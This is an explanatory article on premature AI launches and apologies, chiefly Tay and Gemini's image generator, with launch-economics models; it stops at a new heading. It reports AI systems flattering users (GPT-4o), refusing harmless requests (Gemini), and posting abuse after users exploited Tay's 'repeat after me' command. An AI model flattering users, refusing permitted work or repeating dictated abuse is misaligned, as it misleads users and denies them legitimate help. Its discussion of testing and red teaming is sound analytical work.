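# Premature launches of AI products and the public apologies that follow, from Tay to Gemini and after

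## What counts as a premature launch, and the main cases since 2016

Chatbots and image generators are programs that answer a typed request with new text or a new picture. Since 2016, companies have repeatedly released such products, seen them produce insults, made-up facts or absurd pictures within hours or days, and withdrawn or patched them and apologised. The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within about a day. One of the latest is an image tool that Google added to Google Earth on 30 July 2026 and removed the next day.

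A launch is premature if the product has a serious fault that tests available at the time could have found, and the company could have waited to release it. Launches here include updates and new features as well as new products, since an update can break a chatbot that has worked well for a year. Applying this definition requires a rough understanding of how companies make these products, because faults can enter at several points, some much easier to test and repair than others.

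### How companies build a chatbot or an image generator

A chatbot starts as a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through it, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next word or word fragment, and the developer's software adjusts the numbers so that the correct one becomes slightly more probable. After trillions of predictions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including racist text and confident nonsense, because the training text contains both. This stage rewards similarity to what people have written, whether or not it is true.

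Developers train many image generators differently, by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having the model remove it with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's words. If nearly all the training photographs captioned "doctor" show men, the model will mostly draw men when asked for a doctor.

The next stage is post-training, which shapes how the model answers users. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or pick the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards what they preferred. The model's faults at this stage come from those preferences, so it learns to flatter users if raters like agreement and to refuse harmless requests if raters punish every risky answer.

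The company then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that it places before every conversation and can change without retraining the model. An engineer can edit the prompt in minutes, so this is the fastest way to fix a problem, but it can also do damage quickly because one new sentence affects every conversation at once. In some image products, a hidden instruction also has a language model rewrite the user's request before the image generator receives it, so the user may get a picture of something they never asked for.

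Filters come last. They are separate programs that check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. A list of banned words misses any insult that avoids those words. A small model trained to recognise hate speech does better, but it still misses some and blocks some innocent text. Engineers use the word "guardrail" for filters and for instructions or training steps with the same purpose.

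Two more sources of trouble lie outside the company. Many chatbots fetch web pages or posts while they run, and may repeat a forum joke as advice. Users also supply their own material, sometimes to cause a scandal. If a product learns from its conversations, hostile users can change how it behaves later. Microsoft intended Tay to learn this way. In its apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company said it had put the chatbot on Twitter because more interaction would teach it more.

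### Three questions to ask of a failed launch

A fault counts as foreseeable if someone could have predicted its general kind. Anyone who had spent time on Twitter could have predicted that strangers would try to make Tay post vile messages, even though nobody could have predicted the exact wording. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard in comparing AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It matches the two by type of risk, because a warning written beforehand can name only the kind of harm. Of 1,901 incidents, 852 (44.8%) belonged to a type that the company had already disclosed to investors. One of these was a message from Google's Gemini chatbot in November 2024 telling a student to die.

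That figure is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which could apply to nearly anything that goes wrong. Critics can therefore easily show that a failure was foreseeable, and it would be a mistake to fault a company on that basis alone.

A more important question is whether tests available at the time could have found the fault. In 2016 a company that wanted hostile messages for a trial had to get people to type them, whereas today it can have one language model write thousands and another grade the replies. If outsiders can reproduce a fault without special access, that is good evidence that the company's own staff could have found it before launch. The day after Google unveiled its Earth tool, journalists at the news agency AFP used it to fabricate satellite views of an explosion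 in Paris and a nuclear site in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026).

Whether a launch was premature also depends on who would have been harmed by a delay, and how badly. A patch that closes a security hole may have to go out half-tested. Tay was an entertainment product for Americans aged 18 to 24, and it is hard to see what they would have lost by getting it a month later. Fear that a rival will be first puts real pressure on a company, but the company can still wait. It can also release the product to a few thousand people before launching it to everyone.

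A launch is premature only if the answer to all three is yes. Even then, haste may not be the main problem. Sometimes the product does what the company built it to do, and the public objects to the company's decision. When Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed a failure of content controls. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), critics responded that the choice to weaken the guardrails had made the harm predictable. More testing helps with a design choice only if someone with authority uses the extra time to reverse it.

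A single bad output doesn't show that a company rushed a product or designed it badly. Chatbots choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can produce a harmless answer many times and an appalling one once. If a fault appears in one answer out of 10,000, a trial with 1,000 test questions will miss it about nine times in ten (0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.90). If the public then gets a million answers on the first day, about a hundred will contain the fault, and one screenshot is enough to cause a scandal. The same 1,000 questions will almost certainly expose a fault that appears once in a hundred answers, provided they resemble what users ask. A screenshot doesn't show how often the fault occurs or what the company tested before launch, and both are needed to judge whether the company was careless or unlucky.

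### The main cases, 2016 to 2026

The thirteen cases below all became public scandals, and in each the company withdrew, restricted or changed the product. Not all were premature launches, and in several it is disputed whether haste or design was to blame. Times are measured from the launch or update, except for Apple (from the BBC's first complaint) and Grok's image editing (from the feature's spread in late December).

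| Date | Product | Fault | Time until the company acted | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Tay, Microsoft's chatbot on Twitter | Racist and abusive posts after users manipulated it | About a day | Took it offline |
| December 2020 | Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot from Scatter Lab | Hateful remarks about minorities | About three weeks | Suspended it |
| November 2022 | Galactica, Meta's model for scientific writing | Invented papers and false science in a scholarly style | Three days | Removed the public demo |
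| February 2023 | Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot | Threats and declarations of love in long conversations | About ten days | Capped the length of conversations |
| January 2024 | Customer-service chatbot of the parcel firm DPD | Swearing, and mockery of DPD itself | About a day after an update | Switched off the AI part |
| February 2024 | Gemini's image generator, Google | Historically false pictures of people | About three weeks | Paused pictures of people |
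| May 2024 | AI Overviews, Google's search summaries | Absurd advice, such as glue on pizza | About two weeks | Patched it and showed it for fewer searches |
| December 2024 | Apple's summaries of news alerts | False headlines under the BBC's name | About five weeks | Suspended summaries for news apps |
| April 2025 | Update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT | Extreme flattery of users | About three days | Returned to the previous version |
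| July 2025 | Update to Grok, xAI | Antisemitic posts and praise of Hitler | About a day | Deleted posts and suspended text replies |
| December 2025 | Grok's image editing on X | Sexualised pictures of real people | About two weeks | Limited it to paying users, then blocked some edits |
| July 2026 | Meta's image tool for Instagram | Let users make pictures from other people's public accounts | Three days | Shut it down |
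| July 2026 | Google Earth's "create image" tool | Realistic fake satellite pictures | One day | Removed it pending stronger guardrails |

Accounts differ on how long the Instagram tool was available. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, says it lasted a week, while PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026) reports that Meta launched it on a Tuesday and closed it three days later. Three days is almost certainly right, because Miller (2026), in *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*, reported the closure on Friday 10 July.

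In seven of the thirteen cases the company acted within about three days. Quick discovery by the public is some evidence that a fault was easy to find before launch, and sometimes it was. But it isn't proof, because a million curious users try more things in an afternoon than a test team does in a month. The interval also depends on how much the fault embarrasses the company. Apple's false headlines appeared one at a time on people's phones, whereas everybody on the platform could see Grok's posts.

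### What incident databases count

Thirteen scandals in ten years may seem like a lot or very few. Two public databases are the obvious places to look for a wider count.

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, collects reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Contributors submit the reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide what qualifies. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024; before 2022 the yearly number had stayed below 100. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an automated database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort clusters of news stories into incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor's monthly count of incidents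 reached 435 in January 2026, and by 3 December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in all.

Very few entries in AI incident databases are failed launches. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. The two largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political influence operations, with 25. Most entries in these two groups concern people who used a working product to deceive somebody. The OECD includes an even broader range of items, such as a warning by Elon Musk that AI could end humanity, which it listed among its hazards for 2 December 2026.

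Totals also depend on how incidents are counted. Allmendinger and colleagues combined both databases with a third, discarded OECD entries in which they found no harm, merged duplicates, and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. That is under half of the OECD's running total, although much of the difference consists of hazards. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the OECD's software gathers articles about an event for only four days, so a later article may be listed as a separate event. Human editors also skew the data. Atherton became curious about manipulated videos in Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press, producing a cluster of Kosovan incidents that partly reflects one person's research. For the same reason, entry numbers don't show how many incidents happened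 in a given year. They rose from 1361 at the end of January 2026, in Atherton's winter roundup, to at least 1828 by mid-November, but many of the new entries concern earlier years.

Even with all this cleaned up, the count would not be a failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together: how likely an incident is to be recorded, how much people use AI, and how often a given amount of use does harm. If use doubles and nothing else changes, the count doubles, though no product has become worse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes how public attention also inflates the AI Incident Database's numbers, while routine failures may get less coverage as people get used to them.

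Embarrassing launches probably go unreported less often than other failures. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident enters a database only if someone detects the harm, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fall within its scope. Their example of an incident very likely to be recorded is an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. Most cases in the table fit that description. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear in a database. Companies' own reports do little to fill such gaps. In the sample of Allmendinger and colleagues, the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves.

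The larger gap in the data is the total number of launches, because a launch that goes well produces no incident, no apology and usually no article. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI systems that act on a user's behalf, likewise warns that people seldom report controls that work, so its counts cannot be used to estimate how common failures are or how effective controls are. For some products, outside data helps. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides driverless-car incidents by miles driven, which California's vehicle authority records. There is no comparable register of AI launches. The thirteen failures would be a rate of 13% if companies made 100 launches like those in the table over the decade, but only about 0.26% if they made 5,000.

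The table omits successful launches, which also limits what it can show about prevention. Microsoft had filters, user studies and stress tests for Tay, and Tay failed anyway. That failure does not show that such tests are useless, because the launches they rescued are not in the table. A single case can show only what the company knew, what it tried, and which step would have caught the fault.

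## Finding the cause: Tay and Gemini's image generator

The Tay and Gemini scandals had different causes, though they look similar. Tay posted praise of Hitler after hostile users pushed it to produce abuse. Gemini drew Black and Asian people in Nazi uniform, and users could get a false picture like this simply by asking for a German soldier. A test that would have caught one fault could easily have missed the other.

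### Tay's sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft had some reason to be confident about running a chatbot when it released Tay. It had offered one called XiaoIce in China since 2014, and by March 2016 about 40 million people were using it for stories and conversation. According to Microsoft, this success made the company wonder whether a similar program would captivate people in a very different culture, and Tay was its first attempt to find out.

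XiaoIce's record with forty million friendly users was good evidence that people enjoy talking to a chatbot, but it gave little indication of what happens when a group of users sets out to wreck one. Motherboard, a technology site, pointed out after Tay failed that XiaoIce had never been subjected to the kind of abuse that Tay was.

Microsoft did test Tay. It wrote that it had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the chatbot under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". That purpose suggests it tested Tay with people who wanted a pleasant chat. Microsoft added that it had prepared for many types of abuse, but didn't name any. Motherboard found this baffling, since abusive users were the most obvious danger on Twitter.

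On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft put Tay on Twitter, where anyone could write to it and read its replies. Tay's last post, which eWeek dates to just after midnight, said that humans needed sleep. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it* reports that Tay ran for 16 hours, while Microsoft refers more loosely to the first 24 hours. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), as republished by Zeus News, and eWeek both put the number of posts at more than 96,000. Both probably took the number from the counter on Tay's profile, so their agreement is weak confirmation, but nothing contradicts the figure.

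Tay posted 96,000 times in 16 hours, or about 100 times a minute. No team of people could have read every post before it went out, so automatic filters were the only check on what it published.

### How users got abuse out of Tay

The easiest method was to tell Tay to "repeat after me", and it would repeat whatever came next. The Verge found that many of Tay's nastiest posts were copied this way. Copying involves no learning, so Tay would have repeated a slur as readily in its first minute online as in its last. But anyone who saw a screenshot without the user's message would think Tay had come up with the slur itself.

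Users may also have changed what Tay wrote when nobody was dictating. Harvard's *Tay*, a student essay, argues that Microsoft fed users' tweets back into Tay's training material without carefully filtering them. If so, abuse from one group of users would surface later in answers to others. Some replies fit this account. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism", according to TechRadar. As far as the report shows, nobody had dictated that sentence. But the association could have come from that day's conversations or from text that Microsoft had used before the launch. To find out which, someone would have to ask the same question of the version of Tay that existed on the morning of 23 March, and only Microsoft had it.

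Microsoft wrote that a subset of people had made a coordinated attack on "a vulnerability" in Tay, and that the company had made a critical oversight for this specific attack, but it did not say what the vulnerability was. Dictation and unfiltered learning are therefore both outsiders' explanations, though dictation is very well supported because anybody could watch it happen. Much of what the public saw was the users' own text, though it is impossible to say how much now that Microsoft has deleted most of the offensive posts. The popular story that Twitter turned an innocent chatbot into a Nazi within a day therefore goes further than the evidence.

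Tay still meets all three conditions for a premature launch. The general kind of fault was foreseeable, as TechRadar wrote on the day Tay went offline. Microsoft could have waited. Testing would have exposed the dictation fault in under a minute if one employee had typed "repeat after me" and a slur.

The learning fault, if there was one, would have been harder to find. A test would have needed many hostile people typing for hours, but Microsoft had the means to recruit them. One reader of the Harvard essay suggested paying teenage Xbox players to break Tay before its release, and another suggested a trial in a small closed community.

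Haste was only part of the cause, because Microsoft had also made some risky design choices. Tay repeated text on command and learned from strangers, all in public under Microsoft's name. The Harvard essay proposes limiting Tay to certain topics or filtering tweets before Tay learned from them. Either would have made the product safer without more testing. But although Microsoft wanted Tay to learn from users, it is hard to believe that anyone there wanted it to post slurs, so a test that produced them would very likely have changed the design.

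### The bias that Google wanted to correct

Gemini's fault came from an attempt to fix an older problem. Image generators mostly drew white people, and usually showed people in prestigious jobs as men. Google researchers had found these biases in Imagen, an image model they introduced in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022). They had trained it on about 860 million captioned pictures, many of them from the web. It tended to draw people with lighter skin and to show professions in line with Western gender stereotypes. The researchers decided not to release it, and warned strongly against putting such models into products without close attention to the training data.

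*Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues, 2023) measured bias in two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model. Each version drew ten pictures for each of 340 requests that mentioned neither ethnicity nor gender. In the newer version's pictures, 91% of the people had light skin and 68% were men. The skin figure is rough, because the software used to classify the pictures agreed with human labels on skin tone only 63.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% for gender.

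Leaving it to users to ask for what they want works less well than a company might expect. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of newer image models, describes earlier research in which explicit requests for pictures that went against a stereotype had only a limited effect.

Google preferred to correct the default. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company's users came from all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* adds the more commercial argument that a varied set of pictures is more likely to include one the user likes, since the chatbot has no information about who is asking.

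OpenAI had already done something similar. When it built its image model DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT, Platformer's writer noticed the chatbot adding gender and race to his picture requests. Albergotti (2024) reports in *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma* that OpenAI's rules for DALL-E required equal representation. The aim was therefore common in the industry, and Gemini's trouble must have come from how Google carried it out.

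### Two ways to correct an image generator

One method is further training. Esposito and colleagues combined 57 ethnicities and 170 professions with ages, genders and settings, and had a language model expand the combinations into about 89,000 detailed descriptions. They generated a picture for each description, then trained Stable Diffusion on the pictures. The share of women in the images produced by the older version of the model rose from 31% to 47%.

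That was close to an even split, but small changes in the method made the model overshoot. When the researchers left ethnicity and gender out of the captions, the share of women rose to 61%. When they trained on 11,900 pictures of only dark-skinned people, 81% of the people the model generated had dark skin, up from 18%. A balanced set of 35,600 pictures brought the three skin tones much closer together, at 39% light, 26% medium and 34% dark. This kind of training changes how the model depicts people in general, and it doesn't separate out the cases where history or the meaning of a word determines what a person should look like.

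The other method is to have a language model rewrite the user's request, with a hidden instruction to vary the people in pictures. It might turn "a portrait of a pope" into "a portrait of a South Asian woman as pope". The image model then correctly draws the rewritten request, which already contains the false detail.

This method takes little work, but it adds variety to any request that doesn't mention gender or race. It therefore treats a request for a pope like a request for a professor, even though a person would know that popes have been men and that professors can be anyone.

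Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured how prompting for diversity affects the historical accuracy of generated images in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They assembled 756 groups of people from real historical events, such as the participants in a particular battle or congress, and used Wikipedia to establish which races or genders took part. They then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". They used software to classify the faces and compared the results with the historical record.

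With no added phrase, DALL-E 3 correctly included or left out about 64.9% of the seven racial groups in the classification. With either of two added phrases, the figure fell to about 56.5%. The average loss is small, roughly half a racial group per picture, but it hides the worst cases because it includes many groups of people that really were racially mixed. The gender figures are less reliable because, under one of the phrases, all four scores for DALL-E 3 are identical to those for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error.

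The same team also tested a remedy in which a language model looked up who had taken part in the event and added those facts to the request before the image was generated. DALL-E 3's score rose to about 69%, higher than with no added phrase.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, reached a similar result with a simpler method. They wrote 60 short prompts, of which 20 left gender and race open, such as "farmer" and "professor", and 40 settled one of them, such as "pope" and "Roman legionary". Applying random variation to every prompt added women and ethnic groups where they didn't belong. The researchers then had a language model complete a sentence several times about what the face of a pope, or a farmer, looks like, and added the majority answer to the image request. Of the methods they tried, this worked best both at varying the open prompts and at leaving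 the settled ones alone.

Both studies appeared after Gemini's failure, so Google could not have copied them. But Google did have a capable language model in Gemini.

### What happened to Gemini in February 2024

Google added image generation to its chatbot at the start of February 2024, a few days before it changed the chatbot's name from Bard to Gemini. The feature used Imagen 2, a successor to the model that Google's researchers had declined to release in 2022. Around 20 February, users of X began to share historically inaccurate pictures made by Gemini. Google replied on X on 21 February that showing a wide range of people was generally a good thing, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". It paused the generation of all pictures of people on 22 February, and Raghavan published an explanation the next day.

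An Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) lists some of the best-known pictures, including a Black woman as a founding father of the United States. The news agency could not establish which requests had produced them. This matters because anyone can ask for a Black founding father and then post the picture without the request. Accounts from people who described what they had typed are better evidence. Deedy Das, a former Google engineer, told Allyn (2024) of the American broadcaster NPR that he had asked for a picture of an Australian person and got three Asian people and one Black person. Google's own admission is stronger evidence than such accounts.

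Raghavan confirmed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests, wrongly treating them as sensitive.

He did not explain what "tuned" meant. According to Platformer, Gemini rewrote users' requests. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*, blames technical errors in fine-tuning (further training), but also mentions software guardrails on top of the model. Rewriting is the likelier explanation and fits what people saw, but Google's post doesn't confirm it. An engineer could have removed a single hidden instruction within minutes, yet Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the pictures of people to be off for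 a few weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses 'unacceptable,' promises fix* (2024). The delay may mean there was a second cause, or only that Google planned more careful testing before the relaunch.

The historical fault must have been easy to see. Gemini seems to have returned four pictures at a time, as it did to Das. If the correction chose a man or a woman with equal probability for each picture, 15 in 16 requests for a pope would include at least one woman, so a tester who made a single request would almost certainly have seen the problem. Google has not published the real odds, but they would have to be very different for a tester to miss it.

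The same arithmetic shows why it is risky to infer much from a single screenshot. If the correction chose evenly among four ethnic groups, one of them white, a set of four pictures would contain no white person about 32% of the time (0.75 to the power of 4). An even random draw would therefore often produce a set like Das's four Australians. His pictures show that the draw ignored who lives in Australia, but they are no evidence that Google had told Gemini to leave white people out.

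Random selection can't explain Gemini's refusals. According to The Information, it would not draw a white pope but did draw a Black one. The day before Raghavan's post, Platformer attributed the refusals to the rewriting as well. That is possible if the request to draw only white people conflicted with an instruction to vary them. Raghavan instead wrote that Gemini had become too cautious in general over time, and that Google had not wanted it to refuse pictures of any particular group. His account doesn't explain why Gemini was so much more cautious about some groups than others.

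The Associated Press also tried Gemini on 23 February, and Gemini refused to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. These refusals are weak evidence of the fault Raghavan described, because Google may have blocked these politically sensitive subjects on purpose and had paused pictures of people the day before.

### The dispute over testing and values

Google's critics and defenders agree on most of these events but disagree about what more time would have changed. A few more weeks would have prevented the scandal if the cause was too little testing. But if Gemini's output resulted from what Google's staff believed, the testers would have seen the same pictures and approved them.

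Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in San Francisco, "We definitely messed up on the image generation," and mostly blamed "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). Brin was well placed to know, but this explanation is also the more comfortable one for Google, since a company can test more without changing its views.

Others with less at stake said much the same. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work, but that Google's staff probably had neither the time nor the resources to do it properly. According to SiliconANGLE, insiders told Bloomberg that the feature had passed several internal reviews, but that Google had not tested all the ways it might produce unexpected results. The incomplete testing proves little, because no company tests every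 possibility. The more interesting claim is that reviewers looked at the feature and approved it.

NPR's report, carried by the local station WKYU (2024), suggests why Google's testing might have missed the fault. Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, says in it that the company tests its products on its own employees, who are "in the same bubble". The report adds that Gemini refused requests containing the word "Nazi" but accepted "1940s German soldier". Somebody at Google had evidently considered Nazi pictures as hateful content, but apparently nobody had checked how the correction affected pictures of German soldiers. More hours of testing by the same people might not have helped, whereas a tester interested in military history would have found the fault at once.

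Fox Business' *Former Google employee* offers the most dramatic evidence of haste, but it is also some of the weakest. An anonymous former employee said that reviewers had judged Bard unsafe and that managers overrode them because Google was losing to ChatGPT. Google replied that these were old claims reflecting one person's view. The claims also concern the earlier launch of Bard, not Gemini's image generator specifically.

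*Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called Google "woke" over the pictures. Their case starts from Google's own account, in which Raghavan wrote that the company had deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people. An anonymous former researcher at Google Brain, the company's AI laboratory, went further and called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it", in an interview with The Free Press that Mind Matters (2024) quotes. The remark is an opinion about Google's culture and includes no example of a specific decision.

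Gemini's text answers are better evidence. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recounts how users turned to the text model after Gemini stopped generating pictures of people, and found related problems. In one answer, Gemini equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. A clumsy instruction to the image generator can't explain that answer. Like the refusal to draw white people, it suggests a slant throughout the product.

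Brin said Google did not know why Gemini leaned left in many cases and had not intended it, according to Quartz. He added that anyone who tested other companies' models deeply, including Musk's Grok, would find similar things. If he was right, the slant came from something the models share, such as their training text. Wan and colleagues similarly got historically inaccurate images of the founding fathers from DALL-E 3, a competitor's model, by adding one phrase about diversity to the prompt, so adding such a phrase can cause the error whatever the engineers believe.

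Both sides can also cite the memo that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sent to staff on 27 February. He wrote that some responses had "shown bias", which sounds like an admission about values. But most of the measures he announced concern procedure. They include improved launch processes, "robust evals" (fixed sets of test prompts run before release) and red teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail before release. He also promised structural changes and updated product guidelines, and updating the guidelines makes sense only if something was wrong with the old ones. Albergotti, who published the memo, concluded that nobody at Google had set out to make the pope a woman, and that the affair was a sign of how fast the company was now moving.

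If a document showed that a tester had reported a picture of a Black Nazi soldier before the launch and a manager had dismissed the report, the critics would be right that more testing was pointless. Raghavan's account mentions no such report, and even the anonymous former employees don't allege one. Without it, the most plausible reading is that Google made a deliberate choice and then applied it carelessly. On this reading, Google meant to show varied football players, which it defended after the scandal and which no amount of testing would have removed. The historical pictures resulted from carelessness, and Google stopped defending them almost as soon as people complained. The uneven refusals remain the best evidence against this reading, and Google has never properly explained them.

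Gemini's launch was premature where historical pictures were concerned. Google could reasonably say that the research of the time dealt mainly with too little variety. Papers that warn of historical errors, such as *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), came later and cite Gemini as their example. But Google didn't need research to see that a rule for varying people would go wrong for groups that did not vary. An employee could have written a list like the 60 prompts of Friedrich and colleagues in an afternoon. Google could also have launched the feature with landscapes and animals and held back pictures of people until they were ready, which is roughly the restriction it adopted on 22 February.

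### An attack and an ordinary request

Tay's testers and Gemini's testers would have needed different skills. Tay's testers had to anticipate how people would deliberately abuse it. Even if Microsoft had disabled "repeat after me", users could have found another phrase that worked the next day. A clean result from this kind of test therefore covers only the attacks that the testers thought to try. Gemini's testers could have found its errors in historical images by typing requests that the public was sure to type, as long as they knew what a correct picture would look like.

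This makes Google's failure harder to excuse. Microsoft could truthfully say that people had wanted Tay to fail, even if it should have expected them. Most of Google's users were just asking for pictures. Some looked for embarrassing results once the story had spread, but they used requests that any schoolteacher might make.

Yet Tay went offline within a day, while Gemini went on drawing people for about three weeks. The easier fault lasted longer because Gemini showed each picture to one person, who might just try again, while journalists could search everything Tay had written. For most of February, thousands of users may have seen Gemini's fault without any of them making it news. A company that waits for public complaints will find faults late in any product that people use privately. To find them sooner, it has to check a sample of the output or ask the first few thousand users what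 they got.

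## The decision to launch: why companies release before they are ready

A company that finds a fault early may still decide to launch. Each week of delay costs it money or helps a rival, whereas a public failure may never happen. If one does, the company can usually fix the software while people are using it, for much less money than a carmaker would spend fixing cars it has already sold.

### The economics of fixing it later

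Economists described the temptation to release early long before chatbots became popular. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on patching it afterwards. An early release brings in money sooner but contains more bugs. The two choices reinforce each other, because a company that spends more on patching can accept the extra bugs of an earlier release.

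Market size matters because nearly all the cost of a patch is in writing it. A patch that costs $1 million to write costs $1 per user with a million users, but one cent per user with 100 million. A carmaker that has to replace a $100 part pays $100 per car no matter how many cars it has sold. The model therefore predicts that a software company with a larger market will release earlier and with more bugs, while market size will not affect the quality of physical goods.

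The 2006 published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* finds, more surprisingly, that a software company without competitors releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because users get more value from a product than they pay for it. When a release is delayed, users lose that extra value but the company loses only its own revenue, so it is in less of a hurry than they are.

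Competition brings the release date forward. When Arora and colleagues added a second company to the 2003 model, the company whose product was worth more to customers always released earlier than a monopolist would. Its product had more bugs at release, but customers got it sooner and with better support.

An early release with bugs isn't always bad for the public, but that argument suits a spreadsheet program better than a chatbot. Someone who buys a spreadsheet program can expect a few bugs and pay less for it, whereas the BBC got nothing in return when Apple's software put false headlines under its name. A patch also can't help a user who has already followed dangerous advice.

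### A worked example

Suppose that a company gains $10 million for each week earlier it launches, and that a public failure would cost it $100 million. Both figures are invented. Further testing lowers the chance of failure, quickly at first and then more slowly once testers have found the faults that are easy to find.

| Weeks of further testing | Chance of a public failure | Expected cost of failure | Gain lost by waiting | Total cost |
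|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| 1 | 18% | $18 million | $10 million | $28 million |
| 2 | 13% | $13 million | $20 million | $33 million |
| 3 | 11% | $11 million | $30 million | $41 million |
| 4 | 10% | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million |

The company does best to wait one week, but if its managers compare only launching immediately with waiting the full four weeks, they will launch immediately.

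Now suppose a rival is about to launch, so that each week of delay costs $15 million. Waiting one week then costs $33 million in total, and the company should launch immediately, though its product is no safer than before. If a week's delay still costs $10 million but the cost of a failure triples to $300 million, the best wait increases by only one week, to two weeks.

The same calculation can include the public. If a failure costs users and bystanders $200 million on top of the company's $100 million, the best wait for everyone combined is two weeks, and the company launches a week too soon. But if users also gain $10 million from each week of earlier access, the best wait is again one week. Judging whether a company launched too early for the public's good therefore requires a rough idea of both what the failure cost other people and what they gained by getting the product sooner.

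### Google's change of mind about waiting

Google faced this choice in the winter of 2022–23. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had a chatbot called LaMDA that it had not released to the public. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI work, replied that Google ran much more "reputational risk" by giving wrong information and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, took the same view.

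This position is sensible under the model, because a famous company loses more from a scandal and should test for longer. But ChatGPT had made waiting riskier. Fortune recounts that users called it "a Google killer" within hours, because one written answer often seemed better than a page of links. Google earned most of its money from advertising around those links. In December Pichai issued a "code red", an order to focus on such products, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*. In March 2023 Google opened limited access to Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. The danger to Google's reputation remained, but the company had accepted it within about four months of ChatGPT's launch.

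Google's hurry was evident before the public could use Bard. The company announced the chatbot on Monday 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Google's advertisement included an answer in which Bard wrongly credited a space telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023) describes what followed on the stock market.

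Chatbots make errors like this all the time, but here Google had chosen the example itself and could have checked it with its own search engine. B&T's *Alphabet Loses $144 Billion After Bard AI Blunder* quotes the company's reply that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process, something that we’re kicking off this week". Google had therefore announced the product before this programme of outside testing began. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, told TechCentral that Google had rushed the announcement because it was scrambling to catch up. He was judging from outside the company, but Google's own timetable supports his view.

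### Sydney, the chatbot in Bing

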